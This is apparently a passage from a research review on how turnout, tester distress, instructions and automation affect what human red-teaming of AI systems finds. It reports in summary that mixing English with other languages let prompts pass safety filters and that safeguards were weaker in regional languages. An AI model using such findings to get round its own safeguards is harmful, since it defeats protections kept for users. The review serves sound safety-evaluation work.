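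Participants found the work demanding, rating their effort at 8.4 out of 10 and their frustration at 5.75. Their distress rose by an average of about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, a large effect. They also became more conscious of stigma and felt less positive about their group, although their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five had reactions worrying enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support.

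Yet 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed that they couldn't continue. Four thought it was long enough, and one asked to stop ten minutes early. Most said they would take part again. They valued what they had learned about AI and hoped to protect other people from the same prejudice. A tester can therefore be distressed and still want to continue, so an organiser can't use one to predict the other.

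Both successful and failed attacks upset some testers. One participant was proud of a successful attack but hurt by the chatbot's answer. Another failed every time and felt ashamed of repeatedly trying to make the chatbot call people like them inferior. Some others were relieved when it refused. In most programmes, a tester who fails may go through this distress for no reward.

Other testers may not be as willing to return. Kim and colleagues warned applicants about the content, excluded seven who showed signs of trauma, and paid participants $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours even if they stopped early. They asked participants about their experiences soon after the test, when people may have felt involved or wanted to be polite. The study had no comparison group. It also did not follow people afterwards, so it doesn't show how long the distress lasted or whether anyone would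 have accepted a second invitation.

### Three voluntary weeks

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring continued participation in *WeAudit*, a study of a website where ordinary users look for bias in AI image generators. They recruited 45 students from two classes at an American university. The students tested a model for 40 minutes and submitted 164 reports between them. They could then use the site's discussion forum for three weeks.

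Seventeen of the 45 students, or 38 per cent, posted a total of 62 comments. This is not a retention rate for testing, because commenting on a report is different from looking for new bias, and other students may have read the forum without posting. The researchers published no dates for the comments, so we can't tell whether the discussion lasted three weeks or ended after two days.

Some students who did little testing contributed a lot to the forum. Of the nine who posted at least four comments, seven had submitted only one or two reports. One student with eight comments and a single report said discussion was more enjoyable than testing. A programme that counted only reports would have classed this student as barely active.

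Four months later, the researchers wrote to the 37 students who had agreed to further contact, and 17 replied. About half of those 17 said they had since looked for bias or harm in AI systems in daily life. If that means eight people, the share among the original 45 students could be from 18 to 80 per cent, depending on how many of the other 28 had also done so.

### The people surveys miss

People who quit early are the least likely to answer a survey of testers. Akgul and colleagues acknowledge this survivor bias in their study. Of the 155 people in their rating survey who said how long they had been hunting, only three had started less than a year before. Six interviewees said they would not consider a programme without a promise of legal protection. Anyone who had avoided bounties altogether for that reason would not have been in the sample.

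Surveying only current members can be misleading. Suppose 100 people join a programme and 60 leave, 30 of them because of duplicates. Of the 40 who stay, four consider duplicates a serious problem. A survey of current members would find that 10 per cent see duplicates as a serious problem, but the figure for everyone who joined is 34 per cent. The organiser might then ignore the cause of half the departures.

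Who answers a survey may also explain why different groups give different reasons. Open-source contributors who had already stopped mostly blamed changes in their own lives, such as a new job. Bug hunters, most of whom were probably still active, complained mainly about how programmes treated them, and lack of time ranked low. Hunters who quit because a new job left them no time probably wouldn't answer a survey about bounties, so lack of time may be undercounted, though hunters may also differ from open-source contributors.

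Small samples also make the estimates imprecise. One of the 20 people (5 per cent) in the South Korean study stopped early. Even if the 20 had been a random sample of all possible testers, the true share who stop early could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 25 per cent.

An organiser could avoid much of the survivor bias by paying a random sample of everyone who registered, including those who never started, to answer a short survey three months later. The organiser could then compare their answers with the log. If people who said they would return did so no more often than the rest, stated intentions would be a poor guide for planning.

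### What testers ask for

Testers have made many suggestions, but researchers have tested few of them, and hardly any for their effect on whether people return.

| Request | Who makes it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Appreciation and contact with the vendor | Loyal bug hunters | A randomised test of awards on Wikipedia, but none in AI testing |
| Examples to start from | Participants in both studies of AI bias | Both studies provided examples, but neither had a group without them |
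| Faster replies and regular updates | Bug hunters | Only proposed |
| Protection from legal action | Bug hunters | Only proposed |
| Payment for effort as well as results | Some bug hunters | Only proposed |

Examples seem to help beginners, but they may also narrow what people test. In *WeAudit*, students who looked at more examples submitted more reports for each prompt they tried, though keener students may have done more of both. Students who looked at many examples also often submitted close variations on them.

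Another form of support is help from AI. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 71 students tested AI systems with and without it. The experiment can show how the help changes people's work, but because every student used both versions, it can't show which one would bring more people back later.

Emotional support is at an even earlier stage. Kim and colleagues provided a guided meditation, a debriefing and monitoring by people trained in counselling, but did not test these measures separately. They propose that programmes also count safe answers from a model as achievements, which would give testers credit for failed attacks. A 2026 workshop, *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, still aimed to develop principles for "effective, humane red teaming".

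Some improvements for bug hunters would take little effort. Akgul and colleagues suggest frequent updates when a decision takes a long time, and examples of what past reports earned. Four interviewees said that when their report was marked as a duplicate, being able to see the original reassured them that the company was telling the truth, even if they weren't paid. An organiser could offer this access to a random half of the people who submit duplicates and compare how many in each half send another report. The organiser would have to hide any details that were still dangerous.

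Paying for effort is harder. Students in *WeAudit* tried an average of five sets of prompts for every report, but some tried far more and still produced unusually valuable reports. Suppose two testers each try 20 sets, and one submits eight reports and the other two. At $5 a report, they earn $40 and $10 for the same amount of searching. Paying $1 a set would give each of them $20, but it would also reward people who typed prompts at random, a concern raised by one of the industry practitioners who reviewed the results. A fixed fee for a supervised session, with a bonus for useful reports, would limit both problems, though the organiser would have to pay for the supervision.

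## What uneven effort leaves untested

A programme that loses testers may miss the flaws they would have found. How many it misses depends on how hard those flaws are to find and on whether the remaining testers search in the same places as those who left.

### The chance that everyone misses a flaw

Suppose each tester has a probability p of finding a particular flaw, and no tester's result affects another's. One tester misses the flaw with probability 1 − p, so n testers all miss it with probability:

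chance of a miss = (1 − p)^n

If each tester independently has a 1 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw, 300 testers will all miss it about 5 per cent of the time. If only 60 of them stay active, all 60 will miss it about 55 per cent of the time.

| Each tester's chance of finding the flaw | Chance that 300 testers miss it | Chance that 60 testers miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 0 | 0.2% |
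| 1% | 5% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 94% |

Participation decay matters most for flaws of medium difficulty, because 60 people are enough to find the easy ones and even 300 will probably miss the hardest.

A large crowd is no help with a flaw that only a few of its members could find. If a flaw appears only in Tamil, and a programme has three Tamil speakers who each have a 10 per cent chance of finding it, the chance that all three miss it is 73 per cent, however many other testers there are. If one of the three leaves, that chance rises to 81 per cent. The organiser would need 29 Tamil speakers to bring it below 5 per cent.

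Concentration can have a similar effect. In Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection competition, 50 of the 464 participants made about 88 per cent of the attempts. This matters if some people think of approaches that others would not. Suppose only one person in 50 would ever think of a certain approach. The chance that nobody in a group of 50 thinks of it is 36 per cent, however many attempts they make. In a group of 464, the chance is about 0.01 per cent. The 414 less active participants may therefore have added many ideas, even though they made only about 12 per cent of the attempts.

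### Shared methods and copying

The formula assumes that testers search independently, but many of them learn from the same guides, examples and published attacks. Suppose 300 testers all follow one guide, and there is a 50 per cent chance that its methods can expose a certain flaw. If they can, each tester has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. Otherwise, nobody can find it. Each tester's overall chance is still 1 per cent, but the crowd misses the flaw about 50 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent if the testers searched independently.

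Turnout also matters less in such a crowd. If 240 of the 300 leave, the chance of a miss rises from 50 to 65 per cent. If everyone searched independently, it would rise from 5 to 55 per cent. The organiser might gain more by recruiting a few people with different methods than by bringing back the 240.

Copying can also help. If a shared technique raised each tester's chance of finding a flaw from 1 to 2 per cent, the chance that all 60 testers miss it would fall from 55 to 30 per cent. This only helps with flaws that the technique can expose.

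### Estimating what nobody has found

An organiser doesn't know p, or how many flaws a system has. Biologists have a similar problem when estimating how many animals live in an area. They catch some, tag and release them, then catch a second sample and see how many have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains this method, called capture-recapture, and notes that researchers have also used it to estimate the number of faults in large codebases.

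Suppose two teams test the same AI system separately. Team A finds 40 flaws, team B finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. Team B found half of team A's flaws. If it was equally good at finding the rest, its 50 flaws are about half of the total:

estimated total = 40 × 50 / 20 = 100

The teams found 70 different flaws between them, so about 30 remain unfound. This estimate is imprecise because the numbers are so small. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the total runs from about 76 to 121 flaws, which would leave between 6 and 51 unfound.

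The estimate is too low when the teams are similar, and the error can't be detected from the counts. Suppose the system has 200 flaws, but 100 of them can't be found with the methods both teams use. One team could find 40 of the other 100 and the second team 50, with 20 in common, and the estimate would still be 100. The organiser would think 30 flaws remained when the true number was 130.

Teams that divide up the work cause the opposite error. If one team tests text and the other tests images, they will find few of the same flaws, and the estimate will be too high. False reports also inflate it. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows that if one list is complete and correct but only half the items on the other are genuine, the estimate is twice the true number. Reviewers therefore have to remove invalid reports and match duplicates before anyone uses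 the counts in an estimate.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, treating each inspector's findings as one capture. No public AI red-teaming event appears to have published such an estimate. In the nearest recent test, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) estimated how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from all of its activity logs, then checked the estimates against a separate, complete record.

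In the main experiment, the 95 per cent interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of data problems. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 97 to 90 per cent. The estimate combined two kinds of activity log with a record of the system's final state. When Theodoro used only the activity logs, which tended to lose data at the same time, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. Two red teams that tend to miss the same flaws could mislead an organiser in a similar way.

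Theodoro's simulations also show that such an error is hard to notice. When the activity logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state, the interval contained the true number only 19 per cent of the time but was barely wider than before. An organiser therefore can't rely on a narrow interval to show that an estimate is sound.

With many testers instead of two teams, an organiser can use a formula by the statistician Anne Chao:

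flaws not yet found ≈ (flaws found by exactly one tester)² / (2 × flaws found by exactly two testers)

If 30 flaws were each found by one tester and 15 by two, the estimate is 900/30, or 30 unfound flaws. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies this approach to a different problem, treats the result as a minimum and notes that it covers only what the same sampling process could eventually find. The estimate would omit flaws in Tamil if nobody tested in Tamil.

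A related method, Good–Turing estimation, gives the chance that the next valid report will describe a new flaw. If 30 of 200 valid reports describe flaws that nobody else reported, the chance is about 15 per cent. A low figure could mean that testers have found nearly everything, or that they keep searching in the same places. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies the method to situations that an AI system may meet in use but that its data do not cover.

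All these estimates depend on duplicate reports, which bounties usually treat as waste. To use them, an organiser would have to hide findings until the test ends and give people a reason to report flaws that others may already have found.

### Who was missing from Adversarial Nibbler

Adversarial Nibbler is a public competition in which people look for innocent-seeming prompts that make image generators produce harmful pictures. Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Nibbler* that 214 people tried at least one prompt in the first round, from July to October 2023, and 88 of them (41 per cent) submitted a result. They estimate from website visits that about 57 per cent of participants were in North America, 21 per cent in Asia, 13 per cent in Europe, 7 per cent in Latin America and almost none in Africa.

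The organisers advertised on X and on Kaggle, a site for data scientists, and held hackathons at colleges including Harvard and Carnegie Mellon. The gap therefore arose during recruitment, so better retention would have kept more of the same kinds of people.

For the second round, the organisers held events in sub-Saharan Africa, spoke at developer conferences in Ghana and Nigeria, and ran webinars and office hours. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) reports that this time 83 of the 111 participants came from the region. They found harms that depended on local slang or on mixing English with African languages. Some participants considered a picture of a cat's eye potentially unsafe because of local associations between cats and witchcraft.

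Recruiting African participants only partly closed the language gap. Of 3,716 prompts, 127 (3 per cent) used African languages. Those prompts covered at least five languages, an average of at most about 25 prompts per language.

In a larger follow-up, *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), students at four universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab earned an average of $120 to $150 each. Each university agreed to produce 5,000 prompts in twelve weeks. Lecturers supervised the students, and the two Indian universities set weekly quotas. All four finished within about 11 per cent of the target. Contracts and supervision can evidently maintain the volume of testing, but the researchers published no weekly figures on how many students stopped.

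The students submitted 26,139 examples. In 15 per cent of them, students chose "Other" on the submission form for the type of harm or attack and explained it in their own words. They reported pictures that broke religious rules or local laws, or that showed bad omens. One from Ghana showed Ga fishermen working on a Tuesday, which is taboo.

Only 83 of the students' roughly 20,500 distinct prompts also appeared among the 2,396 Nibbler prompts used for comparison. This is weaker evidence of new findings than it seems, because two people rarely type exactly the same words. Applying the capture-recapture formula to these numbers gives about 590,000 possible prompts, which is a poor estimate of how many flaws the image generators have. The students were also paid and trained, so the projects differed in more than location.

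The comparison gives better evidence about the range of subjects. Of the Nibbler prompts, 74 per cent referred to something specific to a culture, compared with 58 per cent of the students' prompts, but many of the Nibbler references were to art. The students referred more often to food, places, rituals and law. Rastogi and colleagues also found that much of the Nibbler material with no counterpart in the students' work came largely from one person. A single prolific tester can therefore make the crowd's interests look broader or narrower than they are.

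The students' work also shows why English-only tests can mislead. Many students mixed English with another language in their prompts, as they do in daily life. Rastogi and colleagues ran these prompts through two automatic safety filters, ShieldGemma and Perspective API, then translated them fully into English and ran them again. ShieldGemma had passed the mixed version of 39 per cent of the prompts it flagged in English. With Perspective API, 5.3 per cent of all prompts passed only in the mixed version and 5.0 per cent passed only in English, so mixing languages made this filter less consistent but barely more lenient.

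### Small national teams in Singapore

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries to test four language models for cultural bias in English and eight regional languages. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online over twelve days in December, when the organisers added Tamil.

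In half a day, the experts produced 1,335 findings that reviewers accepted, or about 25 each. The online participants produced 1,887, or about six each, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). The experts had attended workshops beforehand and worked in teams, so skill and persistence don't fully explain the gap.

Reviewers upheld 67.2 per cent of the responses that the experts flagged in regional languages, compared with 49.2 per cent in English. This suggests that the models' safeguards were weaker in regional languages, but the percentages exclude responses that nobody flagged, so they are not attack success rates. The two groups also had different reviewers, with IMDA staff judging the English responses and each country appointing its own reviewer for the regional language. IMDA adds that the experts' language skills influenced the result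 and calls its findings indicative.

Similar evidence appeared two years later. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes an event where more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested whether AI applications leaked data. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that these weaknesses were also more pronounced in regional languages than in English.

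In 2024, 54 experts from nine countries took part, or about six per national team. If each team member has a 10 per cent chance of finding a flaw, all six will miss it 53 per cent of the time. Recruiting more testers would also require more reviewers. IMDA found reviewing the hardest part of the project, because few people knew the languages and cultures well enough and the reviewers who took part in person struggled to finish on time.

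### What the instructions leave out

An organiser can lose coverage even if every tester stays, because rules and instructions influence which failures people look for. In Singapore, teams earned bonus points for finding bias in at least four of the five categories, and each of the four main categories received 19 to 26 per cent of the accepted findings. At DEF CON in 2023, the most popular challenge attracted about twelve times as many conversations as the one on unequal treatment of groups. Singapore's bonus may have helped spread effort more evenly, but there was no comparison group without it.

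The Singapore rules also discouraged long conversations. Participants earned three points for succeeding with one prompt, two points for succeeding with two and one point for succeeding with three, because the organisers wanted short examples for later automated tests. Single prompts produced 86 per cent of the successes. The event therefore provides little evidence about bias that emerges only after a long exchange.

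Feffer and colleagues gave an AI attacker 45 versions of red-teaming instructions, each naming one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail. Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (about 1.31).

The effect of more detailed instructions varied by type of harm. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6 per cent with a broad instruction to 12.5 per cent with a very specific one. On one well-protected model, GLM-5.2, it fell from 13.9 to 5.3 per cent, apparently because naming a severe danger triggered refusals. For psychological harm, the rate fell from 20.7 per cent with the broad instruction to 16.0 per cent with the intermediate one, then rose to 22.7 per cent with the most specific.

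Examples appeared to have a larger effect. Attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 per cent when they did not. But the researchers didn't test the same instructions with and without examples, so other differences between the five originals may explain part of the gap.

The experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many different flaws they revealed, so it only indirectly supports Feffer and colleagues' argument that instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal. An instruction with vivid examples could raise the success rate while leading everyone to imitate the same few attacks. An organiser could check for this by randomly assigning testers different instructions and counting the distinct flaws each group finds.

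### How far automation can replace turnout

Automation can replace many of the attempts that departing testers would have made. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a site where users practise attacking language models. When users automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge, they solved it 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent when they worked entirely by hand. Counting each user's work on each challenge as one case, only 347 cases, about 5 per cent, involved automation.

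A script can keep trying long after most people would give up. One automated session succeeded on its 614th attempt, while the median user made 18 attempts across all challenges. If each attempt has a 0.3 per cent chance of success, 600 attempts have an 84 per cent chance of at least one success, and 20 attempts have a 6 per cent chance. One person with a script could make as many attempts as 30 people who each give up after 20.

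The gap between success rates of 69.5 and 47.6 per cent is not a reliable measure of what automation adds. Users chose whether to automate, and those who could write a script may have been more skilled. The researchers also had to infer who was using automation, and they initially labelled any session with over 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual. People who quit early therefore counted mostly as manual users, which lowered that group's success rate. Users also had more reason to automate the hardest challenges, which would tend to narrow the gap.

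Automated attackers have probably improved since these records ended in March 2025. When Feffer and colleagues repeated their experiment with a frontier model as the attacker, it succeeded more often than the smaller model they had used first. An organiser with access to a frontier model may need far fewer people to produce the same number of attempts.

But automation can also make a programme depend on fewer people. One Crucible user, presumably using a script, made 37,698 attempts, 18 per cent of the total. Losing that user would have removed about as many attempts as losing 2,000 median users.

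Repeated runs of one AI system can also miss the same flaws, like testers who all follow the same guide. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared AI code reviews with a list of flaws from a conventional scanner. In one configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 found every listed flaw in 10 of 17 categories but none in four others. More runs would add little in those four categories.

The AI reviews also reported 161 possible flaws that were not on the list. Snyk (2026) found that 80 of them appeared in only one of five identical runs, and 22 appeared in all five. Repeating a review can therefore turn up more candidates, though some may be false alarms. Snyk sells the scanner that produced the list, so some of the AI's apparent misses could be the scanner's mistakes. The study concerns flaws in code, and an AI attacker may have different blind spots when it tests another model.

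People may still be needed to recognise the failures an automated system produces. Rastogi and colleagues found that the outputs of existing image-safety classifiers often differed from the students' judgements of what was harmful. The researchers also used a language model to sort the students' comments into themes, and they acknowledge that it may have missed some non-Western themes. A system that generated thousands of pictures of Ghana could produce the Tuesday fishing scene and classify it as safe.

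Once someone has identified a failure, a program can keep testing for it after that person leaves. IMDA plans to turn its experts' findings into automated tests because human red teaming takes a lot of resources. These tests would cover what the experts found in 2024, but testing for new slang, customs and uses of AI would still require people who know about them.

An organiser could measure what human testers add by having a crowd and an automated system test the same model separately, then checking and grouping the findings. Suppose the crowd finds 40 flaws, the automated system finds 200, and 35 appear in both sets. Relying on automation alone would miss five flaws. Low turnout would matter little for that model if those five were trivial, but if they included the only serious failure in Tamil, the average number of flaws per tester would be a poor measure of the crowd's value.
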